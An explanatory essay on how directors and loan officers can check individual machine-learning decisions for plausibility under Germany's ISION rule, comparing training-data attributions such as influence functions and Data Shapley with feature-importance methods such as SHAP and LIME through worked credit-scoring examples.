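# Checking whether an algorithmic decision is plausible: data attributions compared with feature importance

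## What does it mean to check whether an algorithmic decision is plausible?

Banks, employers and company boards now base many decisions on machine-learning models, which are programs that derive their rules from records of past cases instead of having a programmer write them. A bank's model may estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a board's model may forecast demand in a new market. The person who has to answer for the decision usually did not build the model and could not follow its arithmetic. That person can still carry out a plausibility check, which means examining a single decision for wrong assumptions, missing information, contradictions and errors that an outsider can recognise.

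The output of many models is hard to check because it is only a number or a yes or no, and the calculation behind it is too complicated for anyone to read. Computer scientists call these models black boxes and have developed several ways of explaining a single output after the fact. A data attribution identifies the training cases (past cases the model learned from) that influenced the output. A rejected loan applicant might hear that similar applicants in the bank's records defaulted. Feature importance gives each input of the present case a number for its contribution to the output. The same applicant might hear that her short time in the job counted most against her and her income most in her favour.

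In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, a study of explanation duties in European law, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) judged feature importance to be the simplest aid to a plausibility check and had doubts about using past cases for this. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the check is for.

### A loan application

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 8 or more:

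score = income in units of €10,000 + 2 × years in the job − 3 × missed payments

An applicant earns €50,000, has been in her job for one year and has missed one payment. Her score is 5 + 2 − 3 = 4, and the bank rejects her.

A loan officer checking this decision might ask whether the applicant really missed the payment, or whether she has savings, which the formula ignores. If the missed payment was a clerical error, correcting it raises her score to 7, but the bank still rejects her. If she did miss the payment but the bank overlooked two more years in the same job, correcting that raises her score to 8 and she gets the loan.

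The formula is simple so that anyone can see what the model did and compare an explanation with it. Real scoring models use more inputs and combine them in ways that nobody can understand just by reading the formula.

### The ISION rule

German company law has a definite version of the plausibility check. It goes back to the ISION judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, of 20 September 2011 (II ZR 234/09). A management board had taken legal advice on a capital increase, but the structure chosen for it was unlawful. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands* (Langenbucher, 2023), the court held that the board should have noticed this.

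Directors who lack the expertise for a question may rely on outside advice, but only under conditions, which Fresz and colleagues summarise as follows:

1. The expert is independent and has the right qualifications for the question.
2. The director gives the expert a full account of the company's circumstances and discloses all necessary documents.
3. The director subjects the advice to a careful plausibility check.

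A director who skips any of these breaches the duty of care and must compensate the company for the resulting damage. The director bears the burden of proof. Other jurisdictions have comparable rules. Delaware's company statute, for example, protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with reasonable care.

Applying the rule to a model means treating the model as the expert, and some conditions fit better than others. Qualification is fairly easy to translate. A bank can measure how often its model is right on average, but that average is little guide to whether the model is right about one new applicant, whose true outcome nobody knows yet. For her, Fresz and colleagues suggest looking at the model's estimate of its own confidence. They leave aside the disclosure condition, which seems to fit poorly in the loan example, because the formula uses only three facts and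 the applicant cannot add her savings. Legal writers disagree most about the plausibility check.

Fresz and colleagues report a consensus that the ISION conditions apply to machine learning, and cite a 2023 article by Annika Buchholz and Elena Dubovitskaya. Langenbucher cites the same article as a rejection of the plausibility check for black boxes. In her account, Buchholz and Dubovitskaya argue that people cannot verify a black-box prediction, so a board may not use one. Both descriptions of the article are probably accurate, since a condition that applies but that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Dubovitskaya also co-wrote the 2024 study by Fresz and colleagues, which treats explanation methods as a possible solution.

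Florian Möslein proposed a less demanding standard in 2018, under which managers should know the basic functions of the system and monitor it regularly. Fresz and colleagues object that this gives managers no effective control over the decisions and that authority then moves from the human to the machine. The objection seems right for individual decisions. A bank director could understand the scoring system in outline and review default rates every quarter without learning anything about the applicant who scored 4.

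### Does the check need an explanation?

Langenbucher thinks a board may generally use a prediction that no one can explain. She reasons that boards hire experts because the directors lack the knowledge to evaluate the substance of the advice, so a court cannot sensibly ask them to redo the lawyer's work. On her reading of ISION, the court asks directors to compare the expert's result with their market knowledge, experience and intuition. They need the critical eye of an experienced manager, but they do not have to be better lawyers than the expert. By the same reasoning, they do not have to refute a machine's calculations.

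Her version of the check still requires a director to follow up on a result that seems odd, above all by questioning the data. A prediction from historical data may be out of date after a financial crisis or a pandemic. Data that serve well in general may not suit the company's niche, and some data, such as unverified social media content, are imprecise from the start. In an earlier white paper, *KI in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands der Aktiengesellschaft*, Langenbucher (2023) argued that a check is needed even more with a model than with a hired expert, because a board asks a lawyer about matters outside its competence but consults a model to improve a decision that is its own. Even so, her check does not include retracing the data work or reviewing the code.

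Langenbucher argues that how strictly a court should review the board depends on how much of the decision the model supplies and how much room the law leaves for business judgment. A board that hears about AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, and decides to invest in a new drug has weighed the risk itself and doesn't need to know how AlphaFold works. A bank that hands most of its risk management to a model should face much stricter review, close to that in ISION. She also accepts that some legal rules require an explanation, and discrimination law may be one of them. A bank's board may not let a black box alone determine lending if the resulting loans discriminate indirectly. So even on her view, the board in the loan example might need an explanation.

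Fresz and colleagues call the comparison reading incorrect. In their view, the director examines the expert's report itself, checking whether the expert made wrong assumptions or lacked information, and whether the report contains contradictions or errors that a layperson can recognise. This requires a report that sets out its assumptions and reasons, as a legal opinion does, but a score of 4 comes with neither. An explanation would have to take the report's place, and they think explanation methods could provide one.

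The two positions are closer than they appear in this exchange. Fresz and colleagues concede that comparison with prior knowledge will be a main part of any plausibility check, because laypeople and domain experts have no other meaningful way to judge a model's decision. Langenbucher wants the board to look beyond the result and ask about the data. They still disagree about whether the director needs reasons for the particular decision.

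The clerical error in the loan example supports Fresz and colleagues' view. A score of 4 looks ordinary for someone one year into a job, so an officer who waits for a feeling that something is off would miss the false missed payment. An explanation of the model would expose the error, but so would a printout of the three inputs. An explanation becomes useful when there are too many inputs to verify one by one, because it can direct the officer to those that mattered.

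The dispute is also relevant to the choice between past cases and feature importance. Langenbucher wants the director to examine the data the model learned from, while Fresz and colleagues want the director to examine the reasons for the individual decision. Langenbucher means the data as a whole and does not discuss picking out individual past cases, but someone who shares her view has more reason to be interested in them.

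Later writing has not settled the matter. Langenbucher's *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, a chapter on credit scoring that discusses a European judgment of February 2025, does not return to ISION. It does caution that a person can understand very well how a decision came about and still consider it unfair or unlawful. The consultancy PwC, in an undated blog post that cites a 2025 article, describes the law on directors' duties and AI as still at an early stage. It says that management decides whether to use AI, but that the rules on how to use it are less clear.

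### Plausible decisions, plausible explanations and faithful explanations

People use "plausible" for both decisions and explanations, which causes confusion. A decision is plausible if someone checking it finds that the facts are right, nothing important is missing, and the result makes sense given what they know.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) apply this definition to image-recognition models, whose decisions are often explained with a map of the pixels that mattered. A map is plausible if it highlights the object a human would look at. They contrast plausibility with faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation describes what the model did, and warn that a map can look reasonable to a human and still misrepresent the features the model used. Fresz and colleagues use the term "correctness"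 for faithfulness.

Suppose the bank tells the rejected applicant that it refused her loan because she already has too much debt. This is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, and she may well accept it. But the explanation is false, because the formula does not include debt. This plausible but unfaithful explanation harms her because she reviews her debts and never asks about the missed payment.

An explanation can also sound absurd and still be faithful. Langenbucher describes the German lender Kreditech, whose model gave great weight to an unusual font on an applicant's computer. It later emerged that an online casino used that font. In some cases, "Your font counted against you" would have been the faithful explanation. It would also have been useful, because a typesetter who had the font for work could have pointed out that the model was treating her like a gambler.

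A plausibility check therefore depends on faithful explanations, and a faithful explanation of a bad decision should seem strange to the reader. Fresz and colleagues warn that explanations that sound right but are wrong can strengthen automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output. So it makes sense that they do not require an explanation to agree with what the reader already believes. The reader is supposed to compare the explanation with those beliefs, and tailoring it to match them would hide the signs of a bad decision.

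### What Fresz and colleagues require, and what they claim

To work out what an explanation must offer a director, Fresz and colleagues took twelve properties from a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues and added five that concern the process around the explanation. These are the ones they consider relevant to a plausibility check:

| Property | What it means for a director's check |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation matches what the model did (faithfulness). |
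| Completeness | It covers all factors that influenced the decision, so that a director can reject one that rests on gender, for example. |
| Consistency | Identical inputs lead to identical explanations. |
| Contrastivity | It shows why this outcome came about and not a relevant alternative. |
| Covariate complexity | It shows how inputs work in combination, as far as a layperson can follow, and marks simplifications as such. |
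| Compactness | It is short enough to grasp, which pulls against completeness. |
| Context and controllability | It suits the particular reader, who can adjust it, for instance by limiting the number of inputs shown. |
| Confidence | It comes with an estimate of how certain the prediction is, and another for the explanation itself. |
| Consilience | Several explanation methods agree, as a substitute where none can guarantee correctness. |
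| Coverage | An explanation of the single decision should be enough. |
| Constancy | The director can store it in case of a later lawsuit. |

They end this analysis with a hedged judgment on the two kinds of explanation. The ISION principles, they write, do not limit the type of explanation that a director can use. Data attributions, which they describe at this point as showing similar past decisions, "could also be helpful", but they consider it arguable that past cases are "not specific enough to the decision at hand" and themselves need too much interpretation. They conclude that the simplest aid is an explanation such as feature importance with mathematical guarantees like those of SHAP, a method that uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. They add that the value of these guarantees is debated, and that using several methods together currently seems the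 best way to meet the legal requirements.

This argument does not rest on an experiment. "Simplest" refers to ease of use, and leaves open how many wrong decisions a director would catch with either kind of explanation. Weaknesses in past cases also do not by themselves make feature importance good. Fresz and colleagues call correctness a crucial property, and they name SHAP among the methods that do not necessarily have it.

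Their text is more favorable to past cases than their verdict is. Earlier in the study, they suggest that data attributions might be more helpful for tracing errors, which is at least close to what a director does in a plausibility check. Their summary table also appears to list the data, alongside the single prediction, among the things an explanation for directors should cover, but the recommendation in the same column is "Feature Importance (or similar)".

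## What does a data attribution show, and is it a list of similar past decisions?

Fresz and colleagues first define data attributions by their influence on the output, but treat them as similar past decisions when they discuss directors. The two descriptions give roughly the same list for some models, where the output for a new applicant depends mostly on the past applicants who resemble her. In other models, the most influential record looks nothing like the present case. The records may also contain no decisions at all.

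### Choosing past cases by similarity

Listing similar cases requires choosing how to measure the distance between two cases and how many of the nearest ones to show. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two cases on each input.

The choice of units alone can change the list. Suppose the bank's files contain a nurse who earned €50,000 and had four years in her job, and a waiter who earned €30,000 and had one year in his. Each had missed one payment, like the applicant in the loan example, who earns €50,000 and has one year in her job. With income in units of €10,000, as in the bank's formula, the nurse is 3 away from the applicant and the waiter is 2 away, so the waiter is the nearest case. With income in units of €1,000, the nurse is still 3 away but the waiter is 20 away, so the nurse is the nearest. Under the bank's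 formula, the nurse scores 10 points and is approved, while the waiter scores 2 and is rejected. If the list shows only the nearest case, the units determine whether the applicant sees an approval or a rejection, whereas a list of two would show her both.

The distance calculation doesn't involve the model, so the applicant's nearest neighbours would stay the same even if the bank switched to a completely different formula. Developers can tie the list more closely to the model by measuring distance between the internal values the model computes for each case. The list then shows which cases have similar internal values, but it still doesn't show which cases influenced the model during training.

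### Choosing past cases by influence

A training record's influence on an output is how much that output would have differed if the record had been missing from the training data. The direct way to measure this, called leave-one-out, is to delete the record, train the model again and compare the two outputs.

change = output of the model trained without the record − output of the model trained on all records

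Suppose a bank predicts its loss on a loan from the applicant's missed payments alone:

predicted loss = θ × missed payments

The bank chooses θ by least squares, which means picking the value that minimizes the sum of squared errors on past borrowers. For this formula, θ is the sum of (missed payments × loss) divided by the sum of (missed payments)². Of the bank's three past borrowers, one missed 1 payment and cost it €1,000, one missed 2 and cost it €2,000, and one missed 4 and cost it €8,000. In units of €1,000, θ = (1 + 4 + 32) / (1 + 4 + 16) = 37/21 ≈ 1.76. A new applicant with one missed payment therefore has a predicted loss of about €1,760.

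| Record left out | New θ | Prediction for the new applicant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37/21 | 1.76 | |
| 1 missed payment, loss of 1 | 36/20 | 1.80 | +0.04 |
| 2 missed payments, loss of 2 | 33/17 | 1.94 | +0.18 |
| 4 missed payments, loss of 8 | 5/5 | 1.00 | −0.76 |

The borrower who matches the new applicant exactly has almost no influence on her prediction, while the borrower least like her has twenty times as much. This is because a borrower's weight in θ grows with the square of the number of missed payments, so the borrower with four contributes 16 of the denominator's total of 21.

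Suppose also that the bank rejects anyone with a predicted loss above €1,500. It would reject this applicant, but it would approve her if the borrower with four missed payments were not in the file. An officer who looked up the most similar case would find a loss of only €1,000, which doesn't explain why the model recommended a rejection. Seeing the influence of the borrower with four missed payments would explain it, and would give the officer reason to ask whether one very bad loan should count so heavily against people who have missed a single payment.

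The direction of the change also matters. The borrower with four missed payments raises the prediction, while the other two lower it. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024), a method for selecting explanatory cases, separates the training cases that support a prediction from those that oppose it. A list that mixed the two without labels would be hard to read.

### Estimating influence without retraining

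Leave-one-out requires retraining the model once for each record. This is manageable for a small model. If training takes one second and the bank has 20,000 records, all the runs take about five and a half hours, and the bank can reuse the resulting models for every later applicant. The method is infeasible for a large neural network, which may take weeks to train once.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. They don't delete a record. They calculate how the model would respond to a tiny change in the record's weight and then extrapolate to full removal. Applied to a model's output, the formula is:

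change when record z is left out ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- n is the number of training records.
- L(z) is the model's error on record z. In the borrower example it is the squared difference between the predicted loss and the real one.
- ∇L(z), the gradient, is how quickly that error changes as the model's parameters (here only θ) change. It is large for a record that the model fits badly.
- H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average error over all records. High curvature means that the records together hold the parameters firmly in place. H⁻¹ is its inverse, so firmly held parameters move little.
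- g is how quickly the output for the new case changes as the parameters change. The raised T means that, with several parameters, the formula multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products.

The formula holds because the loss gradients of all the records cancel out after training. Giving z a small extra weight ε adds ε∇L(z) to their sum, and the parameters shift by −εH⁻¹∇L(z) before the gradients cancel again. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the shift by g gives the change in the output.

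Koh and Liang's version measures influence on the model's error for a test case with a known answer. A new loan applicant has no known outcome yet, so a bank would use the version that measures influence on the output itself.

For the borrower with four missed payments, the model predicts a loss of 7.05, and the real loss was 8. The gradient is 2 × 4 × (7.05 − 8) = −7.62, the curvature is 2 × 21/3 = 14, and g is 1. The estimated change is −7.62 / (3 × 14) = −0.18, which would put the new prediction at 1.58, but retraining gives 1.00. For the other two borrowers, the estimates are 1.80 and 1.91, close to the retrained values of 1.80 and 1.94.

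The shortcut ranks the three borrowers correctly but badly understates the influence of the top one. With the €1,500 limit, it would wrongly imply that the bank would have rejected the applicant anyway. The error arises because H still includes the record that the bank is supposed to have removed, and that record supplies most of the curvature. In a file with thousands of borrowers, no ordinary record has such a large share. A calculation called a Newton step avoids this error by calculating the curvature without that record, and here it gives exactly 1.00. Statisticians have used Newton steps for this purpose since at least 1981, and *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds them up to estimate the effect of removing a group of records.

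### When the two lists agree

Koh and Liang compared influence with similarity in two image classifiers, both trained on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They chose a test picture of a fish that both classified correctly. The first classifier was a support vector machine, in a version that compares pictures pixel by pixel. Its influential training images were the ones closest to the test picture. Fish near the test picture mostly helped the classification, and dogs mostly harmed it. The second was Inception, a neural network in which they retrained only the last layer. Influence in that model was much less related to pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs.

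A list of similar cases can be a decent substitute for a list of influential ones if the model works by comparing cases. But an officer who does not know how the model works cannot tell whether it compares cases.

A list of influential cases can also look like a list of similar ones. Nematov and colleagues show a spam filter for which the four most influential training messages were nearly the same text. They complain that a reader learns only that similar messages were labelled "spam". Their own method chooses cases that are both influential and close to the case in question, partly to keep out unusual or mislabelled records, which tend to appear often in influence lists.

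### Records that matter together

Leave-one-out can miss the effect of records that resemble one another. Suppose the bank had two borrowers with four missed payments and a loss of €8,000 each. The prediction for the new applicant would be 69/37 = 1.86. Removing either borrower would lower it to 1.76, so each would seem to matter little, but removing both would lower it to 1.00. In a real loan file, where thousands of borrowers resemble each other, nearly every record has an influence close to zero, and even the case at the top of the list may have made no practical difference on its own.

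Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, deals with this by looking at groups of records. It adds the records to the training data in every possible order and averages how much the result changes when a given record joins. This takes an enormous amount of computation, because n records form 2ⁿ possible groups, each of which needs its own training run (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*). Data Shapley also normally measures how much a record contributes to the model's overall performance. Nematov and colleagues left it out of their comparison for that reason, and because using it to explain single predictions would take too much computation.

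With only three borrowers, the calculation is easy to do for the single prediction. If a model trained on no records predicts a loss of 0, the borrower with four missed payments accounts for 1.21 of the predicted 1.76, the borrower with one missed payment for 0.31, and the borrower with two for 0.24. The most similar borrower no longer ranks last. The description "the most influential past cases" is therefore incomplete unless the bank says which definition of influence it used.

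Zhang and colleagues also describe several methods that need less computation. TracIn adds up, over the steps of training, how closely the change a training record would make to the model matches the change the new case would make. Datamodels trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a simple formula that predicts the output from which records a subset contains. TRAK approximates the same result with far fewer training runs.

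### Past decisions and past outcomes

The borrower records in the example contain outcomes, namely losses, while the nurse's and the waiter's records contain decisions. A bank could train a model on either outcomes or decisions, and the past cases would support different conclusions depending on which it used.

A model trained on past loan decisions imitates the officers who made them. Past cases show how the bank treated other applicants, so they are useful for checking consistency. If the bank approved the nurse and now rejects an applicant with the same income, job history and missed payments, it should be able to explain why. But the comparison cannot show that either decision was right. If the officers were prejudiced, the model will probably reproduce their prejudice, and the past cases will make it look like normal practice.

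A model trained on outcomes estimates what will happen. One past borrower who defaulted is weak evidence about the risk of lending to similar people. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, so it has no outcome for the waiter. If the bank has always rejected people like him, it has no outcomes for any of them and cannot show that the rejections were justified.

Fresz and colleagues give the example of past applicants who defaulted, which uses outcomes rather than past decisions. The difference matters to a director because it is a poor reason to reject someone that similar applicants were always turned down, but it may be a good reason that they often failed to repay.

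Some records reflect both an outcome and a decision. For example, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Readmission is an outcome for the patient, but it also depends on a doctor's decision to admit them.

A bank could also show an applicant other people whom the same model recently rejected. If those people were not in the training data, they had no influence on the model, so their cases are not a data attribution in the strict sense, though they can show that the bank treats similar applicants alike.

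### How accurate are the estimates?

Influence estimates are reliable for simple models. Koh and Liang tested theirs on a logistic regression, a model many banks use for credit scoring. They trained it on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential images, the estimated effects closely matched those measured by retraining the model. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) also reports good agreement for linear models. The mathematics assumes that the error, plotted against the parameters, is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This is true of these models but usually not of neural networks.

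Early results for neural networks were mixed. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects, but their network had only 2,616 parameters, and they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. A 2021 study by Basu, Pope and Feizi was more discouraging. According to *IMU* (2025), it found that the accuracy of the estimates varied with the network's architecture, depth, width and training, and that the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining. According to Nematov and colleagues, Epifano and colleagues countered in 2023 that the estimates were less fragile than they seemed, because retraining involves randomness and is a poor standard of comparison.

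Later research supports the point about randomness. A neural network normally starts from random parameters and goes through its data in random order, so two training runs on identical data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment with a small network and a dataset about concrete. Removing one record changed the outputs so little compared with the random variation that, after a single retraining, the correlation between estimated and actual outputs was close to zero. Averaging over a very large number of training runs revealed the record's influence, and the estimates then tracked the actual effects well.

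One particular model rejected the applicant, so an average over many possible models is not quite what she needs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the training records can change the result. It then calculates their influence exactly by working backwards through every training step. To test this, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the model's actual error on test cases with the predicted error. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

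These numbers are strong evidence that influence in neural networks can be measured. But they concern random groups of records, while an explanation for a loan officer would name individual records, whose effects are much smaller. The exact method also takes a lot of computation. *MAGIC* requires a separate pass through the whole training run for every prediction, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) puts the computation for a run of T steps at T + T log T steps. When there are many predictions to explain, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by measuring well-chosen combinations of predictions and estimating the individual influences from those. Their methods did better than the available alternatives on ResNet-9 and a small language model, but the results are again approximations.

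Even an accurate estimate may point to records whose relevance a reader cannot see. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then selected test questions that only the model with those sentences got right, and checked whether three influence methods could find the sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it, but for another the best figure was 30%. For facts, the best figure was 35% with one collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia.

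Most of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the question. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the ten most influential sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Such sentences may well have contributed to what the model learned, but they would not help someone verify the fact.

On the pattern involving words like "himself" and "herself", the influence methods reached only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found matching sentences every time. A reader would probably find the search results more convincing. But the search compares wording and doesn't use the model, so it would have returned the same sentences for any model trained on those texts.

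## What does a feature-importance explanation show?

Feature importance explains the rejection by measuring how much each input in the applicant's own file contributed to it, relative to a reference case. The reference case may be one particular applicant or an average of many.

Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone who earns €40,000, has been in the job for four years and has never missed a payment. This reference applicant scores 4 + 8 − 0 = 12. For each input, the bank multiplies the difference between the two applicants by the points the formula awards per unit.

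| Input | Applicant | Reference applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000) | 5 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| Years in the job | 1 | 4 | +2 | −6 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Score | 4 | 12 | | −8 |

The contributions add up to −8, the gap between 12 and 4. The applicant's short time in the job counted most against her, followed by the missed payment, and her income helped a little. Her income earns her 5 points in the formula but contributes only +1, because the reference applicant's income earns 4. The contribution is small because the two incomes are close, so it doesn't show that the formula gives income little weight.

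*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applies the same calculation to simple credit models. The paper is for US lenders, who have to give reasons when they refuse credit. The calculation becomes harder when the inputs affect the score jointly.

### How Shapley values divide a joint effect

Suppose the bank adds a rule that deducts 2 more points from anyone who has missed a payment and has been in their job for less than two years. The applicant now scores 2, so the gap to the reference applicant is −10. The bank has to decide how to divide the extra deduction between the missed payment and the short time in the job.

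One approach is to start from the reference applicant and swap in the real applicant's values one at a time. If the bank swaps the years in the job first, that lowers the score by 6 points, and the missed payment then lowers it by 5. If it swaps the missed payment first, that lowers the score by 3 points, and the years then lower it by 8. Neither order is more correct. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players by averaging each player's contribution over all possible orders. Here that gives −7 for years in the job and −4 for the missed payment. Income still contributes +1, so the total is −10.

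The general formula for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- M is the number of inputs.
- S is a group of inputs that does not include i, and the sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's output when it has the applicant's values only for the inputs in S.
- The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

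For years in the job, the change is −6 when S is empty (weight 1/3) or contains only income (weight 1/6). The change is −8 when S contains only missed payments (weight 1/6) or both income and missed payments (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is −7, as before. Data Shapley applies the same rule to training records instead of inputs.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion groups, so the software often estimates the contributions from a sample of them. Some models need less computation. Linear formulas need only the multiplication in the table above, and *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) points to a fast exact method for models built from decision trees, which are common in finance.

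### What it means to leave an input out

Most models cannot run with a blank in the application form, so the bank has to fill in the missing values to calculate v(S). With a single reference applicant, it can use that person's values. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over all cases that share the known values. For example, if the bank knows only that someone has one year in the job, v(S) is the average score of everyone with one year in the job. This is hard to calculate when few people share a combination of values, so they offer an approximation that treats the inputs as independent and fills the blanks with values from applicants in general.

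The two versions can give different values even for an input that the model ignores. Suppose the file records years in the job twice, once from the applicant and once from her employer. The two figures always match, and the formula uses only the applicant's. The average applicant has four years in the job, and job tenure is unrelated to the other inputs. Under the averaging definition, both figures give the same information about the score, so each gets −3. If the bank fills the blanks independently, the applicant's figure gets −6 and the employer's gets 0.

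This matters to a director who wants to reject decisions based on gender, the example Fresz and colleagues use for completeness. The averaging definition can give gender a contribution even though the formula doesn't contain it, because women and men in the file differ in job tenure. The independent version gives gender exactly zero, even if job tenure is largely a proxy for it. A director who doesn't know which version the bank used can misread either number.

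Filling blanks independently can also produce records that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of a credit limit, the balance on it, and the share of the limit in use. Changing only one of the three makes the record inconsistent, so they replace all three together and report one contribution for the block. However, the applicant can't tell from this number whether her balance was too high or her limit too low.

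### What the exact sum guarantees

Whichever version the bank uses, the contributions add up to the gap between this output and the reference output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It helps the officer check plausibility because it reveals omissions. If the bank reported a gap of −8 but listed only the missed payment at −3 and income at +1, the officer could see that −6 was unaccounted for.

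But the sum alone does not determine how to divide the gap, since any three numbers that total −8 would pass. Lundberg and Lee add two conditions. A missing input must get a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that only the Shapley formula meets all three conditions. The proof takes v(S) as given, so it does not establish which stand-in values the bank should use, and a different reference case would give different contributions.

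The contributions also depend on the choice of scale. Credit models often work in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of default and the chance of repayment. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a missing input that could put the log odds at 0 or 4 with equal probability. The average is 2, which corresponds to a default risk of about 88%. If the bank averages the two probabilities instead, the risk is about 74%, or 1.05 in log odds. The contributions therefore differ between the two scales, although they add up exactly on each.

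Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show how badly the division can go wrong while the sum stays exact. One of their models has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and these outputs:

| | Second input = 0 | Second input = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First input = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case to explain, both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. If all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75, which is 0.25 below the output in this case. Learning the first input alone moves the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a change of +0.25. Learning it after the second input moves the expected output from 1.25 to 1, a change of −0.25. These changes average to zero, so SHAP gives the first input 0 and the second input the full 0.25. Yet changing the second input in this case would leave the output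 at 1, while changing the first would raise it to 1.5.

Létoffé and colleagues blame the choice of v(S), not Shapley's rule. They want v(S) to record whether fixing the inputs in S is enough to guarantee the prediction. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) also takes this approach. In the example, it would give all the credit to the first input. The contributions would then no longer add up to the gap in the score, so the bank couldn't use them to check for omissions.

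SHAP's values of 0 and 0.25 do seem to describe correctly how the expected output moves from the average case to this one, but a loan officer would probably read a zero as "this fact made no difference". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this reading is unsafe in general. They consider methods that, like SHAP, give contributions that add up to the gap and treat an input on its own when it doesn't interact with others. For sufficiently flexible models, such as most neural networks, no rule for reading these contributions can reliably beat random guessing about whether raising an input would raise or lower the output.

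This is a worst-case result over a large class of models, so it does not mean that SHAP is misleading for every credit model. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on eight standard datasets. They name linear models as an exception, and the loan formula is linear. Someone who sees that three fewer years in the job lowered the score by 6 points can work out that each year is worth 2. The loan example therefore makes feature importance look more reliable than it would be for the black-box models that need explaining.

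### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the other widely used method. LIME creates many altered versions of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation, which the user can limit to a few inputs. For the bank's original formula, a fit to varied incomes, job tenures and payment records would recover the points per unit, which are 1, 2 and −3.

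Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader needs no technical knowledge to see that such words are a bad reason for the classification, so the example is good evidence that feature importance can expose an implausible decision even when the model's accuracy is high.

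LIME's weights need not add up to the gap, because its users choose how much less to count altered versions that are further from the case. Lundberg and Lee found a way of counting them that does produce Shapley values. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the randomness of the altered versions as a source of uncertainty in the weights. A weighted sum may also fit poorly if the model is highly nonlinear near the case. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for explaining refusals because a sum fitted around a rejected applicant may be wrong for an accepted one.

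Legal and technical researchers also tend to rate SHAP higher than LIME. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) gave SHAP 5 out of 5 both for naming only inputs that influence the output and for not missing any. LIME got 2 on both. On completeness, SHAP got 3 and LIME 2. These scores are judgments based on the literature. ChatGPT made the initial estimates, and the three researchers then revised them. SHAP's two top marks are hard to reconcile with the example from Létoffé and colleagues, in which it assigns importance to an irrelevant input and none to the relevant one.

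### Explaining the score or explaining the decision

The contributions explain why the applicant scored 4 when the reference applicant scored 12, but the decision depends on whether she reaches 8. Clearing the missed payment would bring her only to 7, while two more years in the job would bring her to 8. So would an income of €90,000, although income is the one input that already counts in her favour.

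The table of contributions shows none of this because it doesn't include the pass mark. If the bank lowered the pass mark to 7, clearing the missed payment would be enough to pass, but all three contributions would stay the same.

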